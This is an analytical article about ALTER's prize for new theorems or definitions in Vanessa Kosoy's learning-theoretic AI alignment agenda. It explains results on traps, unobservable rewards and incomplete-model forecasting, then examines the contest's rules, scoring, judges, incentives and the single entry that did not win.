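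In the two-world example, C is a safe baseline. The agent can't learn anything about A or B by choosing C, so it keeps earning 0.5 per step, which is all this new standard requires. Now suppose each time the agent chooses C, it also sees an independent signal that identifies the better action with 90% accuracy. If the two worlds were equally likely at first and the first three signals all favour A, the odds that A is better are 9^3 to 1, or 729 to 1.

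A is still not certain to be safe. Kosoy acknowledges that an agent with a rich set of hypotheses can establish safety only approximately. It must then decide how much risk to accept, and she expects it to be computationally intractable to guarantee that it does this optimally. She thinks a weaker guarantee may be feasible for an agent whose beliefs are close to ones that would let it discover safe actions with certainty.

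#### Metacognitive agents

Kosoy's later work on metacognitive agents, which have their own computer for running programs, offers another way to deal with traps. In the switch example, such an agent could test many settings in simulation before touching a real switch.

If the agent hypothesizes that the world comes from a particular simplicity prior, it can run programs to learn more about what that prior implies, and its plans should get closer to Bayes-optimal. This mainly makes a good plan easier to compute. The general problem remains NP-hard, so the agent has to find patterns that make its particular case easier. The agent also can't learn by simulation whether A or B is the better action in the two-world example, because that would take evidence from the world itself.

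Kosoy told Filan that a simple guarantee could be that if an experiment identifies the universe with almost no loss to the agent, the agent does as well as if it had known the answer from the start. The same could hold for a computation that takes almost no resources to run. She and Appel had not yet proved such bounds for physicalist agents, but she thought they could prove very simple ones.

The approach assumes that running programs is safe, although some programs could exploit a hardware flaw and cause real damage. To address this, Kosoy suggests randomly varying the exact code the agent runs. In her later review of the 2023 article, she called metacognitive agents increasingly important but said an in-depth analysis was still pending. Her undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, lists these agents among her group's main research areas, partly because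 they could explain how an agent should deal with traps.

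## What counted as a substantial contribution

A submission on any of the eight topics had to add to the topic's mathematical theory. ALTER required it to contain at least one of the following:

- a novel theorem, relevant to the topic, that is difficult to prove
- a novel and unexpected mathematical definition, relevant to the topic, with an array of natural properties

ALTER did not define "difficult", "unexpected" or "natural", but it named results from four earlier works that would have qualified when they were new. The results were theorems in two of the works and definitions in the other two. Kosoy wrote all four works, two of them with Appel, so contestants had no example of a qualifying result by an outsider. ALTER also gave no example of a result that fell short.

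### Rewards the agent cannot see

In most reinforcement learning, the agent observes its reward at every step. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Kosoy (2019) asked what an agent can learn when it does not. Her example is Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates to a charity that fights malaria in Africa. Alice wants the donation to save a life but may never see the result.

In some problems of this kind, no agent can do well in every possible world. Suppose a machine has two buttons and a screen that is always blank. In one possible world, the left button leads to a state worth 1 and the right button to a state worth 0. In another, the values are swapped. The agent can press either button at every step, so there are no traps, but it never finds out which world it is in. Whatever it does, it loses at least half the available reward in one of them.

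If the two worlds are equally likely, the agent's estimate of the hidden reward is always 1/2. Replacing the reward with this estimate leaves every policy's expected reward unchanged, but regret no longer measures anything useful. Suppose the agent starts in a state worth 1/2 and the discount factor is 0.99. The discounted estimates add up to 50 for every policy, so the agent seems to have no regret. But an agent that knew which world it was in would collect 99.5, so the true regret is 49.5.

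Kosoy solves this by letting rewards depend only on differences that could show up in observations. An *instrumental state* consists of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe, for every way it could act from now on. The machine's good and bad states lead to the same probabilities of observations, so they are a single instrumental state and must have the same reward. Alice's goal is acceptable because somebody can check whether people in Africa are alive and well.

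The reward must also be *continuous* and *affine*. Continuity means that differences the agent could observe only in the distant future have little effect on the reward. A reward is affine if a state equivalent to a coin toss between two others is worth the average of the two.

Theorem 1 shows that these are exactly the rewards an agent can measure by experiment. An experiment here is a policy that stops with probability 1 in every environment, together with a bounded score for each possible record of what happened. The expected score is a continuous affine function of the experiment's starting state. Conversely, every continuous affine reward between 0 and 1 is the expected score of some experiment with scores between −2 and 2.

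For example, suppose a box has a red button, a green button, and a lamp that may light up after either is pressed. Let x be the probability that the red button lights the lamp, and y the probability that the green one does. The reward (x + y)/2 is affine, and the agent can measure it by pressing a random button and scoring 1 if the lamp lights up. The product xy is not affine, and no experiment can measure it, because the agent would have to try both buttons in the same starting state, and the first press may change that state.

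The harder half of the proof is to construct an experiment for any given reward, even one that depends on observations arbitrarily far in the future. Kosoy approximates the reward by functions that involve only finitely many steps, and builds an experiment for each function one step at a time. The true reward is a first approximation plus a series of smaller and smaller corrections, and the agent randomly chooses one of these terms to measure. If the first approximation is at most 1 and the corrections are at most 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, these bounds add up to 1.5. The agent then measures the first approximation with probability 1/1.5 = 2/3 and the first correction with probability 0.25/1.5 = 1/6. It rescales the scores so that the average comes out right. Each experiment takes a finite time, so the agent always finishes.

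#### The regret bound

Theorem 2 shows that an agent can learn to collect such rewards. Kosoy gives the example of a robot that sorts gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It can see which balls are gold but does not know which metal is heavier, so it has to test a ball. In general, the agent sees which of finitely many states it is in, but the reward there depends on environment rules it does not know. It has an experiment for each state that estimates the reward.

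Let R(γ) be the agent's regret, averaged over its prior. The theorem provides a family of policies, one for each discount factor γ, such that

limsup (as γ → 1) of R(γ) / ∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))] ≤ C.

- t is the longest expected duration of an experiment.
- τ measures how much the agent can lose by being in a bad state instead of a good one. It is finite only if there are no traps.
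- D₁ and D₂ are two measures of how complicated the set of possible reward functions is.
- C is a constant that is the same for every problem.

The cube root goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so a patient agent loses almost nothing.

The agent works in episodes. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if that hypothesis were true. After a random number of steps, T on average, it stops to run an experiment. These interruptions cost roughly (τ + t)/T per step. Longer episodes reduce this cost but leave the agent with fewer measurements, and its mistakes about the rewards then cost roughly

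√[(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)) · T].

If T is chosen to balance the two costs, each is about the size of the cube root in the theorem.

The bound contains a square root when the agent can see its rewards, and a cube root when they are hidden. For γ = 0.999999, where the agent looks about a million steps ahead, the part of the bound that depends on γ is about 0.0037 with the square root and 0.024 with the cube root. Hidden rewards therefore make learning considerably slower.

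The proof is difficult partly because the agent measures rewards only at the end of an episode but collects them at every step. If all episodes had the same length, the agent might always finish in the same state and never test the others. With random lengths, every step the agent reaches has at least a 1/(2T) chance of being the last in its episode. Kosoy uses this to bound the agent's errors in other states by its errors in the states it tests.

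Kosoy needed nine auxiliary propositions for the full argument. She describes one as a simple generalisation of a lemma by Osband and Van Roy, with essentially the same proof, and calls her literature search very cursory. A qualifying theorem could therefore build heavily on known techniques. It could also leave a lot undone, since Theorem 2 excludes traps and Kosoy postponed the case in which the agent sees only part of its state.

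### Forecasts from incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) used convex sets of probability distributions three years before the infra-Bayesianism sequence. Kosoy called these sets *incomplete models*. In one of her examples, every second bit in a sequence copies the one before it. The original bits may come from any source, including an opponent who reads the forecasts. A good forecaster should learn to predict the copies even if it can never predict the originals.

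After each observation, the forecaster gives a probability distribution over the entire future. It has a list of incomplete models, which may be infinite as long as one can number its members 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let Fₙ be the forecast after n observations, and Mₙ the set of distributions that model M allows at that point. Theorem 1 says that there is a single forecaster for the whole list such that, whenever the true distribution belongs to a model M in the list,

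dₙ(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0 with probability 1,

where dₙ is a distance. Several models may be true of the same sequence, and the forecast then approaches all of them.

The choice of distance determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable. Kosoy uses a version of the *earth mover's distance*, which measures how much probability one has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. If a disagreement about the nth bit counts for 2⁻ⁿ, then after 20 observations any disagreement about the future counts for less than a millionth, and even a terrible forecaster would seem to converge. Kosoy therefore rescales the distance after each observation, so that the next bit always matters.

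The theorem also allows Mₙ to be larger than the set of correctly updated distributions, and the result is trivial if Mₙ contains every distribution. When each observation has finitely many possible values, a smallest valid Mₙ exists, and choosing it avoids this problem.

#### Why the proof is hard

Kosoy treats the forecast as a set of prices in a betting market. If the forecast gives "the next bit is 1" a probability of 0.7, a gambler who bets on it wins 0.3 if the bit is 1 and loses 0.7 otherwise. By the forecaster's own probabilities, every bet has an expected profit of zero. The proof has four main steps.

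1. **One gambler.** For any bet, there is a forecast that makes it unwinnable, even if the gambler reacts to the price. Suppose a gambler buys when the price p is below 0.5 and sells when it is above, in amounts proportional to 0.5 − p. At a price of 0.5 the gambler does nothing. For distributions over infinite sequences, Kosoy proves that such a price exists with a fixed-point theorem.
2. **Infinitely many gamblers.** She limits each gambler's budget and combines them all into one, with smaller and smaller weights so that their possible losses have a finite total. If any one of them could win an unlimited amount, so could the combined gambler. The forecaster can therefore prevent unlimited winnings by every gambler whose debts stay bounded.
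3. **Gamblers for each model.** If the forecast gives the next copy a probability of only 0.8, a gambler who knows the copying rule can bet on it and win 0.2 for certain. In general, because Mₙ is convex, a flat boundary separates it from any forecast clearly outside it. This boundary gives a bet that is profitable under every distribution in Mₙ.
4. **Convergence.** Each of these bets has an expected profit of at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk. If the forecast stayed away from Mₙ, the gambler would almost certainly win an unlimited amount, which the forecaster prevents. The forecast therefore has to approach Mₙ.

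The steps are hard to fit together. A gambler's bets have to change continuously with the forecast, or the fixed-point theorem doesn't apply. Bets about the distant future may never fully settle, so the gambler can't make more until the old ones are nearly resolved. Kosoy needed results from functional analysis and the theory of martingales, which are mathematical models of fair games.

The market method came from logical induction, and *defensive forecasting* had used similar ideas in a simpler setting. Earlier literature had also listed predicting such partial regularities as an open problem. Kosoy's theorem gives no rate of convergence for the forecast, and she did not consider computing time.

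Judging by these two works, a theorem counted as "difficult" if proving it took a long argument with tools from several fields, as in a solid research paper, even if it didn't settle a famous problem.

### Why a definition could qualify

The other two examples were Definition 7 of *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, which introduces infradistributions, and Definition 1.1 of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which introduces the bridge transform. ALTER listed each definition together with "the various theorems proved about it" and set no minimum number of theorems.

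The theorems are needed because anyone can write down a new definition. Results about a definition are evidence that it captures more than its inventor put into it. Infradistributions, for example, are more convincing because they can be described as either sets or functions, and the two descriptions always match. Kosoy and Appel, writing as Vanessa and Diffractor, later published a post of further results about them.

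A definition could qualify even if it had an unwelcome consequence. ALTER named the definition of the bridge transform as an example, although the transform led to the monotonicity principle. In the comments on Kosoy and Appel's article, Kosoy acknowledged that this principle made the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome.

### Applying the test

The rules settle some kinds of work quite clearly and leave others to the judges.

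| Kind of work | What follows from the rules | What the judges would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| New proof of a known theorem | Not enough, because the theorem is not novel | Whether the proof also contains a new result or definition that qualifies |
| Counterexample | Eligible, because "this conjecture is false" is a theorem | Whether it is difficult |
| Impossibility result | Eligible as a theorem | Whether it is difficult |
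| Exposition | Not enough without a new theorem or definition | Whether a new formulation counts as a new definition |
| Experiment | Not enough, because the contribution must be mathematical | Nothing, unless it comes with a theorem or definition |
| Partial solution | Eligible if it contains a complete theorem or a suitable definition | Whether that part is substantial by itself |

"Difficult to prove" is a vague criterion for counterexamples, since one might take years to find but only a minute to check. ALTER did not say whether the difficulty of the discovery or of the proof mattered. Impossibility results can also have short proofs. The example of the machine with two buttons and a blank screen proves that some hidden rewards are unlearnable, but the argument takes only a few lines and would probably not have qualified alone.

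Experiments alone did not count as a substantial contribution, even when they addressed a relevant question. Krueger and colleagues had studied agents that take a fixed penalty to see their reward, a special case of Kosoy's setting. According to Kosoy, they reported experiments but no regret bound, so their work would also have needed a theorem or a new definition to qualify under ALTER's rules.

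The prize also excluded expository work, although the agenda needed it. One reader of the physicalism article blamed a "giant wall of math" for keeping people away from infra-Bayesianism. Wentworth's smaller contest in 2023 did pay for explanations.

ALTER confirmed, in reply to a reader's question, that work submitted to academic venues was eligible. Contestants who were unsure about their topic could send Kosoy a research proposal, and she expected to be available to comment on well-written ones. Her comments could help them choose an eligible question, but nobody could tell them in advance whether the judges would find the finished theorem difficult enough.

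### A prize without a fixed problem

ALTER could instead have offered the money for proving one stated conjecture, such as Kosoy's claim that a computer can check certain rules of infra-Bayesian logic for consistency in polynomial time. Any competent complexity theorist could then have checked a proof, and so could software if the proof were written in a formal language. Whoever found a correct proof would have known they had won.

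Under the actual rules, a correct proof was not enough, because the judges also had to assess its difficulty. What is new and difficult to an alignment researcher may be routine to a specialist in convex analysis, as Kosoy and Appel's own doubts about the novelty of their first theorems suggest.

"Unexpected" and "natural" are even harder to assess, since they require people who know the theory well enough to have expectations about it, and there were few such people. One reader interested in naturalized induction wrote under the physicalism article that they were too confused about infra-Bayesianism to comment on it.

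But a fixed conjecture can be the wrong target. Kosoy's conjecture that two simple goals with the same optimal policy must be nearly equivalent was false as stated. A bounty on it would have paid for a refutation without resolving the question she cared about. Her conjecture about superrationality was not yet precise enough for a bounty, because she hadn't decided whether the machines needed a common size limit.

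In a young theory, finding the right definition may also be the main advance. A bounty for proving a theorem can't reward the idea needed to state it. Nobody could have offered money for a proof of Theorem 2 before Kosoy defined instrumental states, because its statement depends on them. The same is true of Theorem 1 on forecasting, which makes sense only with a suitable distance and a rule for updating incomplete models.

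The looser standard therefore suited the state of the agenda, but it put most of the risk on contestants, who could spend months on a correct result and still win nothing. ALTER could have reduced this risk by also offering smaller, guaranteed sums for resolving a few precise conjectures.

Since then, AI has changed what a difficult proof shows about the person who submits it. In November 2026, for example, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that the proof checker Lean has verified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. In 2022, a hard new theorem was good evidence that its author could do research with little guidance, which is what Kosoy wanted to find out, and the rules did not mention AI assistance. Under the same rules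 today, somebody could submit a correct and difficult theorem that they could neither have proved nor explained. The theorem might still advance the agenda, but to decide whether to hire the person who submitted it, ALTER would need to know who chose the question and the definitions, and how well the submitter understood the proof.

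## How entries were scored and what a winner would receive

Contestants could publish their results as a paper on the preprint server arXiv, or as one or more posts on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish. They then emailed the work to ALTER. One reader welcomed the long notice because they had learned of earlier contests on the forum only after the deadlines.

### Who could enter

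Entrants did not need a degree or earlier publications. A team could enter together and, if it won, divide the money equally or by its own agreement. ALTER ruled out any submission whose authors included:

- anyone whom ALTER employed or supported
- a member of ALTER's board
- a judge
- a judge's first-degree relative or romantic partner

A single ineligible co-author disqualified the whole team. The rules excluded some of the people who knew the agenda best, including Kosoy, Appel and a mathematician whom ALTER had hired to work with Kosoy. But the judges' friends, former colleagues and past co-authors could enter. A stricter rule would have been hard to apply, because anyone who had mastered infra-Bayesianism by 2022 had probably asked Kosoy or Appel for help.

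### Finalists and scores

Kosoy alone was to choose three finalists, which she, Adam Shimi, Alexander Appel and Daniel Filan would then judge. Each judge would give each finalist a score from 0 to 4, for a total of up to 16. The finalist with the highest total would win if that total was at least 12. ALTER did not explain what the individual scores meant, so the judges could have interpreted the scale differently.

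The threshold corresponds to an average of 3. A finalist could therefore lose at most four points.

| Scores | Total | Reaches 12? |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 12 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 2, 2 | 12 | Yes |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 3, 0 | 11 | No |
| 4, 3, 2, 2 | 11 | No |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 8 | No |

No single judge could block an entry that the other three rated at 4. If one of those three gave it a 3 instead, a zero from the fourth judge would block it. Two zeros blocked an entry regardless of the other two scores.

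The system also favoured work that at least one judge thought excellent. An entry could reach 12 without a 4 from any judge only if all four gave it a 3.

Kosoy had more power in the first phase, when she chose the finalists, than in the second, when she was one of four judges. She could not block a finalist that the other three judges all rated at 4, but they would never score an entry she had ranked fourth in the first phase. If there were three entries or fewer, her ranking could not exclude any of them unless she was also allowed to choose fewer than three finalists. ALTER did not say whether she was.

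Entries tied for first place would share the money, so two entries tied at 13 points would receive $25,000 each. An entry with 12 points would win the full $50,000 if it alone had the highest score, but nothing if another entry had 13. ALTER called the $50,000 "the main prize" but did not mention any other, so an entry with 11 points would receive nothing.

ALTER planned to announce the winner but keep the scores secret, and it did not say whether authors would learn their own scores. Secrecy spared newcomers the embarrassment of a public score of zero, but it also meant that nobody outside the panel could check whether the judges applied the standard consistently or see how close a losing entry came to winning.

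### The judges

Kosoy and Appel, who had written the benchmark results between them, had long collaborated. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes a 2016 paper they wrote together.

Shimi and Filan had helped explain the theory to others but had no part in the benchmarks. Filan had interviewed Kosoy twice for AXRP, and during the contest he reviewed a draft of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Shimi had written *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, for which Kosoy and Appel answered his questions. He wrote in it that he had trouble following the functional analysis, even with frequent help from Wikipedia. That was twenty months before the contest opened, so he may have learned more by then.

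All four judges knew the agenda, but Kosoy and Appel had created much of the theory, and Shimi and Filan had learned about it partly from them. To score a long proof in functional analysis, Shimi and perhaps Filan would probably have had to rely on Kosoy's and Appel's opinions, in which case the four scores would not have been independent.

Kosoy and Appel could also keep any entry from winning if they both gave it a 1, because it could then reach only 10 points. They could not make an entry win by themselves, because two scores of 4 left it four points short.

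Research on grant reviewers gives some support for choosing insiders despite their bias. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) studied peer review at the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Reviewers were better informed, but also more biased, about projects in their own area. The benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias, so seeking impartial reviewers could have made the decisions worse.

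The case for expert judges was probably stronger at ALTER than at the NIH, because so few people understood the theory. But the bias could also be stronger, since Kosoy and Appel would be judging additions to their own work, while many NIH reviewers know a field that somebody else founded. A theorem that exposed a serious weakness in infra-Bayesianism, which the rules allowed, would have tested their fairness most. There is some reason to expect a fair hearing even then, since they had published the awkward monotonicity principle themselves.

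If contestants expect bias, it can do damage even when the judges are fair. In *When the Experts Are Biased*, Love quotes Li, who asks whether a researcher who expects reviewers to be biased against her field will still put effort into a good application. A learning theorist who preferred a different approach to uncertainty might have had the same doubt about this panel. ALTER could have reduced the problem by asking an outside mathematician to assess how new and difficult each finalist's theorem was, while the four judges assessed its value to the agenda.

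Kosoy had at least given contestants some idea of what impressed her. She told Filan in 2022 that she starts with the simplest model of a problem that is still meaningful, and feels she is making progress when she can prove something about it that takes real work and does not follow directly from the definitions. She then tries to remove the simplifying assumptions one by one. A hard theorem about a toy model could therefore have scored well with her, even if the model was far from any real AI.

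*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also suggests how new definitions might have been judged. Kosoy defends expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, mainly by pointing to the large body of work it supports. She wants a theory to be rich, explanatory, compatible with other knowledge and useful in practice. A contestant proposing a new definition would have been wise to connect it to existing results in game theory or reinforcement learning.

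### The research post

The second reward was a "fast track" to a job, which Kosoy called the "foremost reason" for organising the prize. ALTER would consider hiring at least one winning author who wanted a research post, but it did not guarantee an offer. If several were interested, ALTER thought it quite likely that it would consider all of them, depending on its finances and its capacity to support them.

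For details of the job, ALTER referred contestants to Kosoy's advertisement of April 2022. It described a full-time remote position with a salary of $60,000 to $180,000 a year, which she based on academic salaries in the United States. The researcher could choose any open problem in the agenda, or a new direction that Kosoy considered important enough. ALTER would judge the work by its estimated effect on the risk from AI, not by academic publication metrics.

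The advertisement required a record of mathematical research that included non-trivial original theorems. A reader with a mathematics degree who was still working on a master's in computer science asked whether to apply, and was told that ALTER needed people who could already contribute at a very high level. Someone in that position could instead prove their ability with a prize entry.

The prize was also a cheap way for ALTER to test people. At the advertised salaries, $50,000 would pay a researcher for ten months at the lowest rate and a little over three months at the highest. ALTER would pay the prize only for a finished result, whereas an employee draws a salary before anyone knows what the research will produce. But strong researchers had less reason to take part. When someone asked Kosoy whom she would choose for the post if she could have anyone, she suggested Maria-Florina Balcan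 or Constantinos Daskalakis, two prominent computer scientists. Another reader replied that both surely earned at least $150,000 and had tenure. People like that were even less likely to spend months working for a prize they might not win.

The prospect of a job became less secure while the contest was running. The money for the post advertised in April had come from a programme of the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. In January 2023, ALTER still planned to fund the prize but was looking for money to replace the FTX grant that paid its mathematician. Even with the other grants it was waiting for, it could operate only until the end of the year, three months after the contest closed. By mid-2023, ALTER had been promised money for one researcher on the agenda and was recruiting again (ALTER, 2023).

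### Little guidance by design

ALTER did not promise contestants mentoring, which suited Kosoy's aim of finding researchers who needed little guidance. The job advertisement was also aimed at such researchers.

Contestants could still get some help. Kosoy commented on well-written research proposals, and both Kosoy and Appel often answered technical questions on the MIRIx Discord server. Contestants could also ask questions in the comments under their posts. Anyone who wrote to Kosoy about a proposal or an invitation to the server had to attach a CV and describe any other relevant background.

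In 2022 Shimi led Refine, an incubator run by the AI safety company Conjecture for new alignment researchers, which was built on nearly the opposite idea. He argued in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that without feedback, researchers struggle to stay motivated and to make sure their work is relevant to the core problem. Refine therefore gave its participants as much help as they needed.

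The two programmes' different aims explain part of the contrast. Refine was meant to help people invent their own research directions, while ALTER gave contestants a list of topics, so their work was less likely to be irrelevant. Contestants still needed motivation, because they had to learn a difficult theory and then work on an open problem for months, perhaps without speaking to anyone who understood it. The contest could not distinguish people who could do this because they were independent from those who could do it because they had savings or already knew the mathematics. It would also miss anyone who needed three months of supervision at the start and very little afterwards.

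In its mid-2023 update, before the contest ended, ALTER reported that its first hire for the agenda had been less successful than hoped. Kosoy now planned to give future researchers more guidance and to hire people only once she understood their concrete plans for the work. A prize entry would have helped her understand those plans, because it shows what its author can do and often suggests what they would do next. But since she planned to give more guidance, the ability to work alone was less clearly the quality to select for.

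### What an entry was worth

Whether it made sense to enter depended on the chance of winning, which nobody could estimate well. The following figures are only an illustration.

For an entrant with a 10% chance of winning, the cash was worth 0.1 × $50,000 = $5,000 on average. If an entry took six months and the entrant valued that time at $25,000, the cash alone would justify the work only if the chance of winning was at least 50%. The break-even chance is the cost of the work divided by $50,000, so it varies greatly between entrants.

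| Entrant | Cost of the work | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Already doing the research, needs one extra month | about $4,200 | about 8% |
| Six months, valued at $25,000 | $25,000 | 50% |
| Six months away from a job that pays $60,000 a year | $30,000 | 60% |
| Two people, six months each at $25,000 | $50,000 | 100% |
| Six months away from a job that pays $150,000 a year | $75,000 | None, even if certain to win |

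The cash was therefore most attractive to people who were doing the research anyway. A doctoral student whose thesis overlapped with one of the topics could submit a chapter with little extra effort, because ALTER accepted work that was also going to an academic journal or conference. A newcomer would have to spend months learning infra-Bayesianism in addition to the six months in the example.

The job could make up some of the difference. Let J be the value of the post to the entrant, compared with their next best job. If a winner had an even chance of being hired, entering would break even when

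p × ($50,000 + J/2) = cost of the work,

where p is the chance of winning. With p = 10% and a cost of $25,000, J has to be $400,000. A post that paid $40,000 a year more than the alternative would take ten years to provide that much, and ALTER did not have funding for anything like ten years.

For most entrants who started from scratch, the rest of the reward had to come from the work itself. Someone with a 10% chance of winning and no interest in the job would have needed to value doing the research at $20,000, whether because they enjoyed it, learned from it or thought it contributed to AI safety.

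## The single entry and the decision not to award

Almost everything public about the result comes from two short replies that ALTER posted under its announcement. When a reader asked where to find other submissions, ALTER answered that it had received none so far and expected entries to appear in the forum's list of prize claims. A reader later checked that list and concluded that nobody had ever entered. ALTER replied that it had received one submission, which did not merit the prize.

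The reply did not name the entrant. But LessWrong's index of posts on infra-Bayesianism includes *My submission to the ALTER Prize*, which the user Lorxus published on 30 September 2023 at 16:07 UTC.

Lorxus's post was very probably the one entry, although this is an inference that ALTER has not confirmed under the announcement. ALTER accepted only LessWrong posts and arXiv papers, so any other entrant would also have had to publish their work, and no other post in the index calls itself an entry. Lorxus could still have published the post without emailing it to ALTER, while somebody else sent in the only submission. If the entry was Lorxus's, ALTER waited 378 days to receive it.

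The post linked to a document on the file-sharing site DocDroid. The index has no abstract of the document, and no reader commented on the post. The post's place in the index suggests a connection with infra-Bayesianism, but most of the eight topics are connected with it. The public listing therefore doesn't show which question Lorxus chose or what the document defined or proved. Without the definitions and theorems, nobody can compare the entry with ALTER's test or say whether the judges were right.

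### How Lorxus prepared

Lorxus, whose forum profile reads "Mathematician, alignment researcher, doctor", had already written *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a 28-page exposition published on 1 August 2023, sixty days before the prize submission. Lorxus called it a first draft and compared it to a minimal submission for the bounty Wentworth had offered that spring. It could not have won the ALTER Prize by itself, because explanations did not qualify, but writing it was a thorough way to learn the theory.

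Lorxus expected readers of the exposition to know some decision theory, linear algebra and topology, and a little measure theory. Lorxus replaced most of Kosoy and Appel's notation, finding it often unclear or missing, and included a dictionary between the two versions. The index also lists two resources that newcomers could use without reading the original sequence: a set of public exercises from 1 September 2022 and a video series for beginners that came out five days after the contest opened.

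Some readers still found the exposition too hard. One asked whether an infra-Bayesian agent simply keeps a set of distributions, discards those the evidence rules out, and plans for the worst of the rest. That description leaves out the extra information that Kosoy and Appel's agents keep so that updating stays consistent.

Another reader tried to write the short introduction that they thought was missing. In their example, someone is at least 10% confident that it will rain tomorrow and at least 75% confident that it will not, so they put the probability of rain between 10% and 25%. A ticket that pays $1 if it rains is worth at least 10 cents to them and might be worth as much as 25. At 15 cents, they will neither buy nor sell one. Lorxus agreed that this was roughly the motivation and added that game trees or worst-case expected utility could express it equally well.

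Readers also corrected the mathematics. One found a mistake in the definition of a *k-Lipschitz* function, whose output changes by at most k times as much as its input, and Lorxus added the correction to a list of fixes. A longer exchange was about the basic fact from measure theory that one cannot consistently assign a length to every set of numbers between 0 and 1.

Lorxus put two numbers in the same group if they differ by a fraction, then argued that if every group has length zero, the whole interval has length zero, and that if every group has the same positive length, the interval is infinitely long. But lengths have to add up only for a *countable* collection of sets, one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there are uncountably many of these groups. Each group can therefore have length zero without contradiction, and each does.

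A reader questioned the counting and suggested grouping numbers that differ by an irrational number instead. Lorxus thought this would also work and admitted mixing up two versions of the proof. But the suggestion does not produce groups, because 0.1 and 0.2 would each belong with √2/2 but not with each other, since they differ by a fraction. The standard proof keeps Lorxus's original groups, picks one number from each, and shifts the resulting set by every fraction between 0 and 1, wrapping around at the end. There are countably many of these copies, they all have the same length, and together they fill the interval exactly, so the set's length can be neither zero nor positive.

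The fact is true and well known, and the slip was in a comment, so the exchange is weak evidence about a document that Lorxus finished two months later. It is better evidence of how a newcomer had to work. Volunteers checked the exposition after Lorxus published it, and they caught some errors and missed others. The prize entry got less public checking because it appeared on the last day.

The August post invited job offers as well as corrections, so the research position may have been part of the attraction. Lorxus later spent a summer in MATS, the research training programme, working on a different subject, Bayes nets. These are diagrams that show which variables depend directly on which, and the project was to work out when a probability distribution that fits one diagram must also fit another.

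### Eligible work that nobody entered

Other people published on the prize's topics or related ones while the contest was open. If the only submission came from Lorxus, none of them entered. Besides the work already described, LessWrong's index lists *Causal abstractions vs infradistributions* by Pablo Villalobos, *Non-Unitary Quantum Logic* by Yegreg, and *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* by Appel. The following posts came closest to new research or analysis.

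| Published | Work | Author | Affiliation listed | Could the author enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November 2022 | *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* | Martín Soto | None | No known obstacle |
| 26 December 2022 | *Causal abstractions vs infradistributions* | Pablo Villalobos | None | No known obstacle |
| 16 February 2023 | *Non-Unitary Quantum Logic* | Yegreg | MATS | Depends on the meaning of "supported" |
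| 28 February 2023 | *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* | David Matolcsi | None | No known obstacle |
| 11 March 2023 | *Compositional language for hypotheses about computations* | Vanessa Kosoy | ALTER | No, as a judge and board member |
| 14 March 2023 | *Fixed points in mortal population games* | Viktoria Malyasova | None | No known obstacle |
| 26 April 2023 | Post on the monotonicity principle | David Matolcsi | None | No known obstacle |
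| 27 April 2023 | *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* | Alexander Appel | None | No, as a judge |
| 5 July 2023 | *Infra-Bayesian Logic* | harfe | None | No known obstacle |

The index rarely mentions affiliations, so some of the other authors may also have been MATS scholars or had ties to ALTER. It also misses academic papers and posts on traps or intelligence that did not use infra-Bayesianism. ALTER named eight board members in its update at the end of 2023, and only Kosoy is in the table.

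#### Did Kosoy's scholars count as "supported by ALTER"?

Kosoy, an ALTER board member, mentored MATS scholars during the contest. The rules excluded anyone "employed or supported by ALTER", but ALTER did not say whether such mentoring counted as support.

MATS had other sources of money, including a grant of $2,047,268 in November 2022 that the funder Open Philanthropy had recommended (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*). If "supported" meant "funded", a scholar funded only by MATS could enter.

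That reading is more plausible, because Kosoy offered to comment on contestants' research proposals, and if such help had counted as support, everyone who accepted it would have become ineligible. The rules also excluded the judges' relatives and romantic partners but did not mention their students. An entry from Kosoy's own scholar would have created an obvious conflict of interest, because she would have decided whether the scholar became a finalist and then scored the work.

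Researchers funded by ALTER could not enter. In January 2023 this excluded a researcher whom ALTER had found through its AI safety conference. In *Agent foundations track in MATS*, Kosoy wrote that one scholar from her winter 2022 group had since taken a long-term position working on the agenda. If ALTER paid for that position, the scholar became ineligible on taking it.

#### Could any of this work have won?

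Some of the posts did not fit the listed topics well. Matolcsi's comparison with classical theory contained original constructions, but its subject, general performance guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents, was not on ALTER's list. *Fixed points in mortal population games* and *Infra-Bayesian Logic* each addressed a listed topic directly. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* reported that its main search had failed, so to win it would have needed either a difficult theorem, perhaps a proof that no suitable semantics exists, or a definition with enough natural properties.

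The strongest candidate may have been a work that was still unpublished, which Kosoy called the most impressive by her winter 2022 scholars. Its author would have had to publish it to enter, and she did not say whether it was ready before the deadline. Yegreg's application of physicalism to quantum mechanics also addressed a listed topic, but it appeared in February 2024, more than four months after the contest closed.

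People who had already published an eligible post could enter with little more than an email. Even a 1% chance of winning would have been worth $500 on average. Their absence suggests they thought they were ineligible, considered their work far below the standard, or never thought of entering. ALTER could have removed doubts about eligibility by stating that MATS scholars were welcome.

### What remained private

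ALTER's rules kept only the scores secret, but its reply gave no reasons for not awarding the prize. If Lorxus received private feedback, neither Lorxus nor ALTER posted it under the announcement or the entry.

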